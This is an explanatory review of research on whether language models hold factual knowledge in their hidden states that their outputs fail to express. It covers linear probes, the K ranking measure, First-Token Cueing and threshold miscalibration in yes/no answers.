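Gekhman and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 1,080 answers by hand and weighting the results to match the full dataset. The judge agreed with them more than 99.7 percent of the time, though high agreement is easier to reach when wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1. It found practically all the correct answers, whereas requiring an exact match with the gold answer would have found only 19 to 40 percent of them, depending on the relation. Its main weakness was accepting wrong answers.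 About 9 percent of the manufacturers it marked as correct were not. A single such mistake can change K* from 1 to 0, so the researchers use K as their main measure.

### A probe trained on known facts

The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on the hidden states that each model computes for a question followed by an answer. The choice of training examples matters because both of the usual methods can teach a probe the wrong thing.

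One method pairs each gold answer with a made-up wrong answer. The model often assigns low probability to made-up answers, so the probe may learn to detect improbable text, a weakness that Servedio and colleagues exposed in earlier probes. The other method uses answers the model generated. Its wrong answers are plausible, but most of them come from questions the model can't answer, while the correct ones come mostly from questions it can. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model holds the fact, which doesn't help rank several answers to the same question.

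Gekhman and colleagues therefore took both examples from questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, which they treated as a sign that it probably knew the fact. The greedy answer became the correct example. For the incorrect one, they sampled 200 more answers at temperature 2, which makes mistakes more likely, and picked a wrong answer at random. If the question was who wrote *Emma*, the pair might be "Jane Austen" and "Charlotte Brontë". Since the model knows the answer in both cases, the probe can only tell the two examples apart by their answers.

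The researchers trained each model's probe on 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, and training on half as many gave nearly the same performance. They trained one probe per layer and chose the layer whose probe performed best on the development questions. K rose over roughly the first third of the network and then mostly levelled off, with a tiny drop in the last layers.

A probe could do well on this training set just by detecting probability. The correct answer is always the model's greedy answer and the wrong one is sampled at a high temperature, so the correct answer is usually more probable. But in the test, the answer's probability is one of the three scores that the probe has to beat. A probe that had learned only to detect probability would also give low scores to the gold answers that the researchers added by hand, since the model had not produced them in 1,000 attempts.

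### What 40 percent means in points

The probe had a higher average K and K* than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers split the questions for each combination into 50 groups of eight or nine and compared the scores group by group. All the differences were statistically significant. P(True) was the best output score in every combination.

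The 40 percent is a relative gap:

relative gap = (K of the probe − K of the best output score) / K of the best output score

In the Volvo example, the gap between 0.625 and 1 is 37.5 percentage points, or 60 percent relative to 0.625. Over the four relations, the relative gap averaged 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama, for a mean of 40 percent across the three models. Gekhman and colleagues' summary on Google Research's website omits the word "relative", so a reader could easily mistake the figure for 40 percentage points.

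It can't be that large. K never exceeds 1, so a relative gap of 40 percent is only possible if the output score's K is at most 0.714, and the difference is then at most 29 points. Averaging over several models and relations does not raise this ceiling. The table shows how many points each gap would amount to at different starting values, which are chosen for illustration and are not results from the study:

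| K of the best output score | 14 percent (Llama) | 40 percent (average) | 57 percent (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 points | 20 points | 29 points |
| 0.60 | 8 points | 24 points | 34 points |
| 0.70 | 10 points | 28 points | impossible |
| 0.80 | 11 points | impossible | impossible |

Gemma's 57 percent gap therefore means that, for at least one of the four relations, even its best output score ranked no more than 64 percent of pairs correctly. Dividing by the output score's K treats zero as the baseline, although random ranking would give a K of about 0.5. If the output score's K were 0.6 and the probe's 0.84, the relative gap would be 40 percent, but the probe would be more than three times as far above chance.

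The percentage also depends on which questions are included. Gekhman and colleagues dropped the roughly 8 percent of questions for which every sampled answer was correct, since these have no wrong answer to compare. They mention setting K to 1 for such questions as an alternative, which would raise both averages and shrink the relative gap. For example, if the averages were 0.5 for the output and 0.7 for the probe, the gap would fall from 40 to 34 percent. Either choice is valid, but the reported gap covers only questions on which the model makes at least some mistakes.

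Even a large gain in K may barely improve the answers a user sees. Suppose a question has one correct candidate and 200 incorrect ones. If K rises from 0.6 to 0.84, the number of wrong answers ranked above the right one falls from 80 to 32, and the top answer is still wrong. Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among each model's 1,000 samples. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, accuracy rose only from 22.7 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. For Llama, which had the smallest gap, it rose from 22.1 to 25.4 percent.

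An invented example in the paper shows why the two measures can disagree. One model ranks a correct answer first, then three wrong ones, then a second correct answer. It places the correct answer above the wrong one in three of the six pairs, and its top answer is correct. Another model ranks a wrong answer first, then both correct answers, then the other two wrong ones. It gets four of the six pairs right, but its top answer is wrong. K measures how well a model recognises every wording of a correct answer. That ability is useful when the model has to check answers written by others, but makes no difference when it only needs to pick one.

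It is unclear why the gap is four times as large for Gemma as for Llama. Llama's gap is small because its P(True) score came close to the probe's, while its other two output scores were much further behind. Gekhman and colleagues mention training data, training methods and architecture as possible causes. They also suggest that the later stages of training, which turn a base model into an assistant, may concentrate probability on one answer and leave other correct answers with very little, or may favour fluent answers over accurate ones. This would explain why a model doesn't write an answer that its hidden states support. It is less clear that it explains the reported gap, because P(True) only requires the model to accept or reject an answer that is already written out. On the Volvo question, Gemma accepted too many answers, giving four of the six candidates a P(True) above 0.92, including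 two wrong ones.

The comparison between models is not perfectly even either. Gemma got a different prompt because it does not support the separate system instructions that Llama and Mistral received. Only the prompt for Llama and Mistral included an instruction to write "None" if they could not answer.

### Three output scores in place of all of them

The study's own definition requires it to show that the probe beats every possible output score, but it tested three. Gekhman and colleagues chose these to cover the two main approaches, measuring how likely the model is to write an answer and measuring how likely it is to accept one. They had also asked the models to state their confidence as a number on several scales, but this worked poorly.

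The results suggest that the choice of scores affects the size of the gap. Without P(True), Llama's gap would have been considerably larger, and a better output score might make it smaller. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) without showing the model several of its own samples, a step that had improved the score for Kadavath and colleagues. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* instead looks for the correct answer among the tokens the model rates as most probable, and often finds it there. A later section examines how much of the gap such methods can close.

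The requirement to beat every output score may be impossible to meet if taken literally. The tokens' log probabilities differ only by a constant from their raw scores, which are weighted sums of the numbers in the final hidden state. Because there are far more tokens than numbers in that state, one can normally solve for the state from the full list of probabilities. A linear probe on the hidden state can then be rewritten as a weighted sum of log probabilities, which is an output score under the definition.

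The probes on the last layers performed only slightly worse than the best ones, so a score trained on the complete list of next-token probabilities could probably come close to the reported probe. The distinction between internal and output knowledge then depends on which calculations one allows on the output. The 40 percent figure is the gap between a trained linear probe and the best of three common scores, and a different set of output scores could give a different number.

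None of this undermines the practical finding that the model's usual signals rank answers less well than its internal states allow. That matters to people who want better answers from a model, even if the missing information could in principle be reconstructed from 100,000 or more token probabilities.

### A trained probe against untrained scores

The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled pairs based on the same four question templates as the test, while the output scores had no such training. The most worrying possibility is that the probe learned facts from its training pairs and used them on the test questions, so that those facts did not come from the model.

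Gekhman and colleagues have a good answer to this. Besides removing overlapping questions, they trained other classifiers, both linear ones and small neural networks, on the same pairs without access to the model's processing of the text. Some used weighted word counts. Others used the average of the numbers that represent each token before the first layer of Qwen3-32B, a larger model added to the study. On a test with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, all of them were between 49 and 51 percent accurate, although they had fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. A linear probe on the hidden states reached 64 percent. The training pairs evidently contained no facts that helped with the test.

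This control also makes it less likely that the probe relied on a superficial difference between the answers. The correct training answers all matched a Wikidata name exactly, while the incorrect ones could be any odd string a model produced at temperature 2. Many of the correct test answers were also Wikidata names, which the researchers had added. If the wording differed enough to identify correct answers, the word-count classifiers should have had some success. They might still have missed subtler differences, such as whether a string looks like a complete, properly written name.

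But the control doesn't show how well P(True) would do with the same training. Recalibrating it by stretching or shifting all the values would not help, because K depends only on their order, which would stay the same. One could instead put labelled examples in the prompt or train a small classifier to combine the three output scores. One could also train the model itself to give better verdicts, but that would make it harder to tell what the original model had contained. Since Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe only with untrained scores, some of their gap may reflect what any method could learn about this task from 2,000 labelled pairs.

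The 64 percent accuracy is similar to the 55 to 60 percent that Servedio and colleagues found for answers written by older models. In both tests the probe had to judge each answer separately, and it did only moderately well. It can still have a clear advantage in K, as the Volvo example shows, but it is better suited to comparing answers than to deciding whether a given answer is true.

The probe's moderate accuracy also leaves room for a better internal score. The probe was 99.9 percent accurate on its training pairs, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new questions. Gekhman and colleagues did not look for the best internal score because they needed only one that worked. A better probe would raise the K measured from the hidden states, so the internal figure is a lower bound on what they contain. A better output score would also raise the K measured from the output, so the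 gap between the two could grow or shrink.

### One wording and mostly small models

The definition averages K over all ways of phrasing a question, but the study used one template for each relation. Most people would not ask "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", and the wording may explain some of Gemma's difficulty with it. A K* of 1 here means that the probe ranked every pair correctly for one phrasing, which is weaker than the definition requires. Other phrasings could improve the output scores, but they could also hurt the probe, which was trained on only the four templates. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts often failed to carry over from one question format to another, which suggests that the effect of phrasing is worth testing.

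The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. For every model and question, the researchers have to generate many answers, have the judge label them and compute four scores for each. They also cite computation as their reason for using models of seven to nine billion parameters. They didn't optimize the instruction that asks for an answer, and they acknowledge that "a carefully crafted instruction could yield significantly better performance". They wanted plausible candidates, and stopped revising the instruction once the models reliably named the right kind of thing.

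Scoring many short answers to one fixed question makes it easy to keep the wording the same apart from the fact being tested. One could also score whole statements, such as "The Empire State Building is located in NYC" and the same sentence with Paris, but any other difference between the sentences would partly affect the scores.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, using fewer candidate answers to save computing time. They found a relative gap of 12.5 percent, which would lower the average across models from 40 to about 33 percent if included. This is too little evidence to conclude that larger models have less hidden knowledge, since Llama's gap is nearly as small at a quarter of the size, and using fewer candidates may have affected the result.

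Researchers outside the companies that build the largest models usually can't read those models' hidden states, so they can't train this kind of probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* studies such models through their answers and reports that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts but fail to recall 26 to 34 percent directly. Those figures are percentages of facts, while K is calculated from pairs of answers, so comparing them can't show whether the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured grows or shrinks in larger models.

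## Correct answers that do not appear in a thousand samples

The 40 percent gap concerns the ranking of candidate answers that are already written out, but a user needs the model to write the correct answer in the first place. In a second analysis of the same data, Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts where the probe ranks the answers perfectly but the model never writes a correct one.

### Adding the missing answer

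For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong, so the probe had no correct candidate to choose until the researchers added the gold answer by hand. They then checked whether K* changed, meaning whether a score now ranked every correct candidate above every wrong one.

They used K* here because they were looking for facts that a model knows perfectly but fails to write. A rise in K would be weaker evidence, because they set K to zero when there is no correct candidate, so it rises as soon as the added correct answer scores above a single wrong one. K also rose when answers were scored by the model's own probability, and in 97 percent of those cases the samples had contained no correct answer.

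When answer probability was the score, adding the gold answer did not raise average K* for any of the 12 combinations of model and relation. An answer missing from 1,000 samples almost always has a very low probability, so it ranks below the wrong answers that the model writes often. In some cases K* fell, because another wording of the right answer had ranked above every wrong answer and the added wording did not. When the probe provided the score, adding the gold answer raised average K* in all 12 combinations. The probe scored the added answer above every wrong candidate on 9 percent of the questions.

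Gekhman and colleagues also counted the cases that meet three stricter conditions:

- None of the 1,000 samples is correct in any wording.
- The model gives the gold answer a probability below 0.01.
- K* is 1 for the probe once the gold answer is on the list.

On average, 7.2 percent of questions met all three conditions. The second condition should add little to the first, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would appear about ten times in 1,000 samples. The Volvo question does not qualify because Gemma, which never wrote "Volvo Buses", did write "Volvo", which counts as correct.

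The 7.2 percent is about one in eight of the questions without a correct sample. An uninformative score would do far worse, ranking the added answer first about once in 200 questions if there were 200 wrong candidates. On the other seven in eight, the probe scored at least one wrong answer above the correct one, so most of the facts that a model never produces do not count as perfectly known by this test.

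### What better selection could gain

The 1,000 samples can also serve as a way of answering questions, if some rule picks one of them. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model gets right under different ways of choosing:

| Answer used | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
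| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's first choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's first choice, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selection among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Greedy decoding answers only 21.2 percent of questions correctly, probably because many of them are about obscure people and products. Choosing the most probable sample does slightly better, which confirms that greedy decoding sometimes misses the model's most probable answer. This method is the fairest comparison for the probe, which has to do more than find the most probable string. The probe beats it by 1.4 points and beats greedy decoding by 2.5 points, a small gain for a method that needs 1,000 samples and a trained classifier.

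Adding the gold answer raises the probe's accuracy by another 8.3 points. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it estimates how many more questions the probe would get right if the model proposed the gold answer. Gekhman and colleagues express the gain as an additional 40 percent relative to greedy decoding. This is a different quantity from the gap in K, which also happens to be 40 percent. A model with a larger gap in K does not always gain more from adding the gold answer. Gemma had by far the largest gap but gains only 3.9 points, while Mistral gains 11.9.

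The last row counts a question as solved if any of the samples is correct. On average, the samples contained a right answer for 44.3 percent of questions, but the probe chose a right answer for only 23.7 percent. So for about a fifth of all questions, the model wrote a correct answer at least once but the probe did not choose it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing on these questions. In 1,000 attempts to name a musician's record label, for example, a model may hit the right one by going through well-known labels. The 44.3 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what the model knows. It is also not an upper limit for the row above, because perfect selection would reach 100 percent if the gold answer were always on the list.

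### Whether the probe reacts to the form of the answer

On the questions that matter most here, the model wrote every wrong candidate, and the researchers copied the only correct one from Wikidata. The probe might score the added answer higher because of its form, especially since the correct answers in its training also matched Wikidata names.

This kind of shortcut can account for a probe's whole advantage. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose among four sampled solutions to each of 39 problems. It picked a correct one 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the solution's length and whether it contained a line with the final answer, was right 35 times. Most of the sets included a solution without a readable answer, and avoiding it was often enough to pick a correct one.

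The form of a statement also affects how well hidden states separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote statements with typos, unusual word order or negation, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements so that the probes could adapt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on simple true and false statements was at least 0.96 for the original wording, and it fell as the wording became less probable to the model. A probe's score may therefore not depend on the fact alone. These results do not show that a Wikidata name gets a higher score when it is wrong.

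A crude difference in wording is an unlikely explanation, because the word-based classifiers in the previous section failed. Many wrong candidates, such as "BMW" and "Stellantis", are also well-formed names. Every added answer has the Wikidata form, so form alone can't explain why the probe ranked some of them first and most of them lower.

One could test directly for subtler differences in form by inserting wrong answers that also come from Wikidata. For a question about a musician's record label, one could add the gold answer from a question about another musician and count how often the probe ranks it first. If this hardly ever happened, the form objection would fail, but if it happened on several percent of questions, much of the 7.2 percent would be in doubt. The study has no such control, so the never-sampled result is good evidence for the claim but does not rule out differences in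 form as an explanation.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested production without a probe in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Their method, First-Token Cueing, starts the model's response with the first token of the gold answer, and the model generates the rest by greedy decoding.

They applied it to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions in English. They left out questions whose gold answer is a single token, because the cue would be the whole answer. Another language model graded the responses. A researcher checked 200 of its verdicts on a related multilingual set and agreed with 93 percent of them. When the grader was wrong, it had nearly always rejected a correct answer.

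The cue corrected 40 to 50 percent of errors in 13 of the models and 22 to 33 percent in the three with the lowest accuracy. Llama-3.1 70B answered 3,058 questions wrongly, and the cue corrected 47 percent of them. It also turned 4 percent of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them in all but the weakest models.

The token has to be the right one. A random first token lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average. In the two larger Llama models, a wrong token taken from the model's most probable candidates lowered it by 7 to 15 points. An opening phrase with no information about the answer made almost no difference in the 8B model.

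The formula for answer probability explains how one token can have such an effect:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ … aₙ | q, a₁)

The cue sets the first factor to one and leaves the second as it is. If the first factor is tiny and the second is large, the model will almost never write the answer unaided but will complete it easily once it has the start. Sok and colleagues ranked all the tokens by their probability as the first token of the answer and noted where the right one stood. The table gives averages over the 16 models:

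| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Above 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

If the right token already ranks first, the cue leaves the text unchanged, so it corrects hardly anything. The bottom row is the closest match to answers that never appear in the samples. Since probabilities add up to one, a token ranked below 1,000th has a probability under 0.001. The whole answer can't be more probable than its first token, so 1,000 samples would contain that wording less than once on average. The cue still corrects three in ten of these errors. This suggests why a correct answer can be missing from 1,000 samples, although no one has reported using the cue on the questions from *Inside-Out*.

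For each error, Sok and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of the gold answer that, when given to the model, led to a correct response. In Llama-3.1 8B, one token was enough for more than half of the errors that could be corrected this way.

### Separating recall from a good hint

A first token is also a hint. A model given "P" as the start of the host city of the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris without having stored the fact. First tokens in the English questions averaged three to four characters, and longer ones helped more. In Russian, where the first token was often a single letter, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B by 8.9 points, compared with 20.3 points on the same kind of questions in English. Some of the corrected errors are therefore probably guesses based on the hint.

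To separate the two, Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue control. They used questions whose correct first token was outside the top candidates that together held 95 percent of the model's probability. They paired questions from the same dataset that asked for the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and tested each question with its own first token and with its partner's. For the Olympic question, the second cue might be "L", as in London. Each token was the correct start for one question and a wrong start for the other, which cancels out any effect of the token itself, such as "Leon" leading to "Leonardo" whatever the question is.

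The main results cover starts that the model had rated about equally likely, with probabilities that differed by a factor of at most 2.7. If a cue worked only as a hint, both starts should then have had much the same effect. Both did often make the model change its answer, and at similar rates. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correct start changed 74 percent of answers and the wrong one 78 percent. A change of answer therefore does not show recognition. The researchers instead compared how confidently the model continued each start, measured by the average entropy of its next-token probabilities:

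H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. By this measure, all four models continued the correct start more confidently in well over half of the questions:

| Model | Questions | Correct start continued more confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% |
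| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, and with this many questions luck can't explain the difference, but the effect is moderate. Suppose a model recognises the correct start on a fraction *r* of the questions and guesses on the rest. It would then favour the correct start on r + (1 − r)/2 of all the questions. A result of 60 percent gives an *r* of 0.20, and 66.7 percent gives 0.33. By this simple estimate, the models recognised the correct start on a fifth to a third of the questions.

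The recognition may also rest on partial knowledge. A model that has stored only that a writer was Russian could continue "Tol" more confidently than "Hem", though both begin novelists' names. Matching the two starts by probability limits this problem, since a model with such a clue should already give "Tol" a higher probability. Sok and colleagues also repeated the comparison with narrower types, for example matching cities only with cities. In Llama-3.1 8B, the share of pairs in which confidence was higher for the correct start fell only from 72 to 69 percent. The control supports the view that part of the cue's effect comes from information the model has stored about the question, but it can't show how complete that information is.

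### Why the right start rarely wins

If a model continues a correct start more confidently, trying many starts and keeping the most confident answer might work. Sok and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1 8B on all 13,635 English questions. For each letter and digit, they took the most probable token that began with it and let the model complete the answer. The resulting 36 candidates per question included a correct answer for 64.2 percent of questions.

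Choosing the candidate with the highest total probability gave the right answer to 52.2 percent of questions, compared with 50.0 percent for greedy decoding. Beam search, which follows several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable, reached 53.0 percent without trying every letter. Choosing by the probability of the continuation alone, ignoring how unlikely the start was, lowered accuracy to 45.7 percent. It corrected some wrong answers but replaced more right ones.

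The search fails because of the start the model already prefers. On questions where greedy decoding began with the wrong character, the model continued the correct start more confidently than the typical alternative in 83 percent of cases, but more confidently than its own wrong start in only 40 percent. The correct start had one alternative of similar probability in the crossed-cue control, while in ordinary decoding it has to beat the strongest alternative the model can produce.

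Training models as assistants may make that rival more probable. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied errors in which a model chose a wrong first token even though the possible first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. A wrong first token with a probability of 0.57 will be the greedy choice and will also begin most repeated samples. But the right answer was still likely enough to begin many samples in these cases, so it is an extrapolation to explain answers that never appear in the same way.

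Yeom and colleagues also found that some failures happen after the first token. Among errors in which the right first tokens had a probability of at least 0.2, about 80 percent began correctly and went wrong later, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". That share is high partly because the threshold selects questions on which the right start was already likely. These late failures made up between 12 and 37 percent of all errors in the instruction-trained models, and the share was higher in larger models. In Sok and colleagues' table, the right token ranked first in only 7.4 percent of errors. The counts differ partly because Yeom and colleagues accepted the first token of any listed alternative name, while the table uses only the main gold answer. A shared opening such as "Adam" may also be a coincidence, and a cue that supplies only "Adam" can't correct the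 answer.

### Tip-of-the-tongue states in people

Gekhman and colleagues, like Sok and colleagues, compare these failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person can't produce a word they know but feels that it is about to come back. Xie and Wang (2026) review the research on this state in *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*. In a typical experiment, people read the definition of a rare word, such as "a building for aircraft storage", and report whether they know the word. Those in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often give its first letter or its number of syllables. Hearing the first sound often brings the word back, and First-Token Cueing imitates this step.

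A person may fail to recall a word because the connection between its meaning and its sound is too weak at that moment, or because a related word gets in the way, as when someone looking for "lyre" can only think of "harp". The failed search over first characters looks more like the second case, since the model keeps choosing the same wrong start. The similarity is only in behaviour, and Sok and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people and models share a mechanism.

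Cues in the human experiments also give away part of the answer. In *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon in older adults with subjective memory complaints*, Korean participants who had failed to name someone gave the right name 69 to 78 percent of the time after a syllable cue. Korean names usually have three syllables, so the first and last together supply most of the name.

The comparison is weakest on awareness. A person in this state notices that the word is missing and usually says so, whereas a model typically writes a fluent wrong answer. The entropy of the model's first token gives some warning, predicting whether the answer will be correct with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.83 across the 16 models. But high entropy only indicates that the model is uncertain how to begin, not whether it could complete the fact with a cue or never learned it.

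## How much of the gap the model's output probabilities already show

*Inside-Out* defines a probe as revealing hidden knowledge only if it beats every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared theirs with just three. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traces the information step by step from the hidden states to the written answer to find where it disappears. The researchers used logic problems, which have exact solutions, and asked for a one-word reply.

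### A model that answers YES every time

Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, received a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and had to judge whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single edit, which usually reversed its meaning.

The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. Reversing the order of the two options changed nothing, and the model also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules.

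The problems follow 30 patterns of argument, each written for 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 of the patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. The probe's AUC was 0.964, and with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it was correct 89.8 percent of the time.

Logic explains only part of this result, because an edited conclusion can also sound less plausible than the original. A probe given only the conclusions, without their premises, still reached an AUC of 0.817. The premises mattered most when an edit kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. For these edits, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

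### The margin and its threshold

The margin is the difference between the model's raw scores *z* for the tokens YES and NO:

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

If YES and NO are the only options, the softmax function gives YES a probability of σ(m), where the margin m is the YES score minus the NO score. This probability is one half when the margin is zero, so the model answers YES whenever the margin is positive. Anyone who can see the model's output scores can compute the margin, without a probe or any training.

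On the 1,200 problems, the margin had an AUC of 0.887. A valid conclusion usually got a higher margin than an invalid one, so most of the information the probe found had reached the output. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

A model can rank conclusions well and still give useless answers. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.9, 3.4 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.1, 2.5 and 2.0. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, for an AUC of 0.89. But the model answers YES to all six, because every margin is above zero.

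Moving the threshold for a YES answer raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold of about 2.93 on 29 patterns of argument, then counted an answer on the remaining pattern as YES only if the margin exceeded it. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

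No single threshold on this margin could do much better than 81 percent. The probe reaches 89.8 percent, so the misplaced threshold accounts for about 31 of the 40 points that separate the model's answers from the probe's.

Putting four solved problems in the prompt had almost the same effect as the correction. It moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81 percent. The order of the margins changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins with and without the examples. The examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the margins towards the threshold, and only slightly by improving the model's judgement of the problems.

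The size of the offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of -0.93. A threshold fitted to one phrasing worked only partly with another.

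The offset does not come from training the model as an assistant, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none. Model size therefore mattered more for this offset than the later stages of training, which Gekhman and colleagues had suggested might cause part of their gap.

### The probe's lead in larger models

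The table compares three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 1,200 problems:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Correct with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
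| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it wrote freely, simply because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses. Grading only the written text would have made the larger model look worse at logic.

The probe's lead shrinks to almost nothing as the models grow, partly because a margin AUC of 0.980 leaves room for a lead of at most 0.020. The share of the margin's ranking errors that the probe removed fell much less sharply, from about two thirds at 0.6B to around 40 percent at 8B. A harder task would better show whether larger models express nearly everything they compute.

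The remaining lead at 4B also had some practical value. On the 82 problems the 4B model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63 percent of the time.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | moving the threshold |
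| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | nothing that only reads out the verdict |

"Concealed" means that the model computes a verdict that its output scores do not reflect. The word does not imply intent. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), an earlier study of disagreements between probes and outputs, attributed most of them to the probe and the model reaching their predictions in different ways, and only a few to deception. "Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing, but a more flexible classifier might still detect something.

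To test the diagnoses, the researchers built a second task in which the proposed answer alone gives no information about whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to say whether the ant ends at a given position, such as (-3, 2). Every false position is the true end of some other path, so the true and false positions are the same set of coordinates. A probe given only the positions had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

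Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the model had probably not worked out where the ant was. Villuri and colleagues classify this case as "absent". On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704.

The result for short paths weakens the paper's main conclusion, that the output scores already contain most of what researchers call hidden knowledge. The margin captured about 83 percent of the probe's advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) on the logic problems, but only about 43 percent on the short paths. The short paths were also the better-controlled task, because plausibility can't explain the margin's score or the probe's score there. On the logic problems, a score that measured only how plausible a conclusion sounds could have reached an AUC of about 0.8.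 However, both the margin and the probe scored low on the short paths.

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) also found that moving thresholds recovers some, but far from all, of the lost information. They gave Qwen3.5 models logic puzzles with three possible verdicts ("true", "false" and "unknown") and chose the verdict whose full text had the highest probability under the model. The 9-billion-parameter model gave "unknown" the highest probability on 999 of 1,000 puzzles. On one puzzle, the log probabilities were -5.89 for "true", -6.18 for "false" and -3.49 for "unknown".

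Their correction adds one fixed number to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false". They chose the numbers so that each verdict would come up about as often as it should, which takes as few as 25 examples and doesn't require their correct answers. On the puzzle above, the correction added 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false", giving -2.64 and -4.63. "True", the right verdict, then had the highest score.

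When the puzzles used vocabulary that was new to the probe, the correction raised the 9B model's accuracy from 33.3 to 60.2 percent, but the probe reached 83.0 percent. For the 2B model, the correction reached 38.1 percent and the probe 66.1 percent. Without any correction, the 9B model's raw scores for the three verdict words alone were right on 57.4 percent of the same puzzles. Adding up the log probabilities of the whole answer text therefore lost much of the information.

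### When the answer's text gives it away

In the experiments described so far, the answer was a single word from a fixed list. Most of the studies in the second section let the models write freely, so the text itself could show whether an answer was right.

Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write the conclusions of the logic problems themselves and having two other language models grade them. They then tried to predict the grades on new kinds of problems, once with probes on the hidden states and once with ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and whether it was complete. For the 4B model, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. Combining the two did not improve the predictions.

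The reason is mundane. When these models failed, they often wrote fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone can recognise without looking inside the model.

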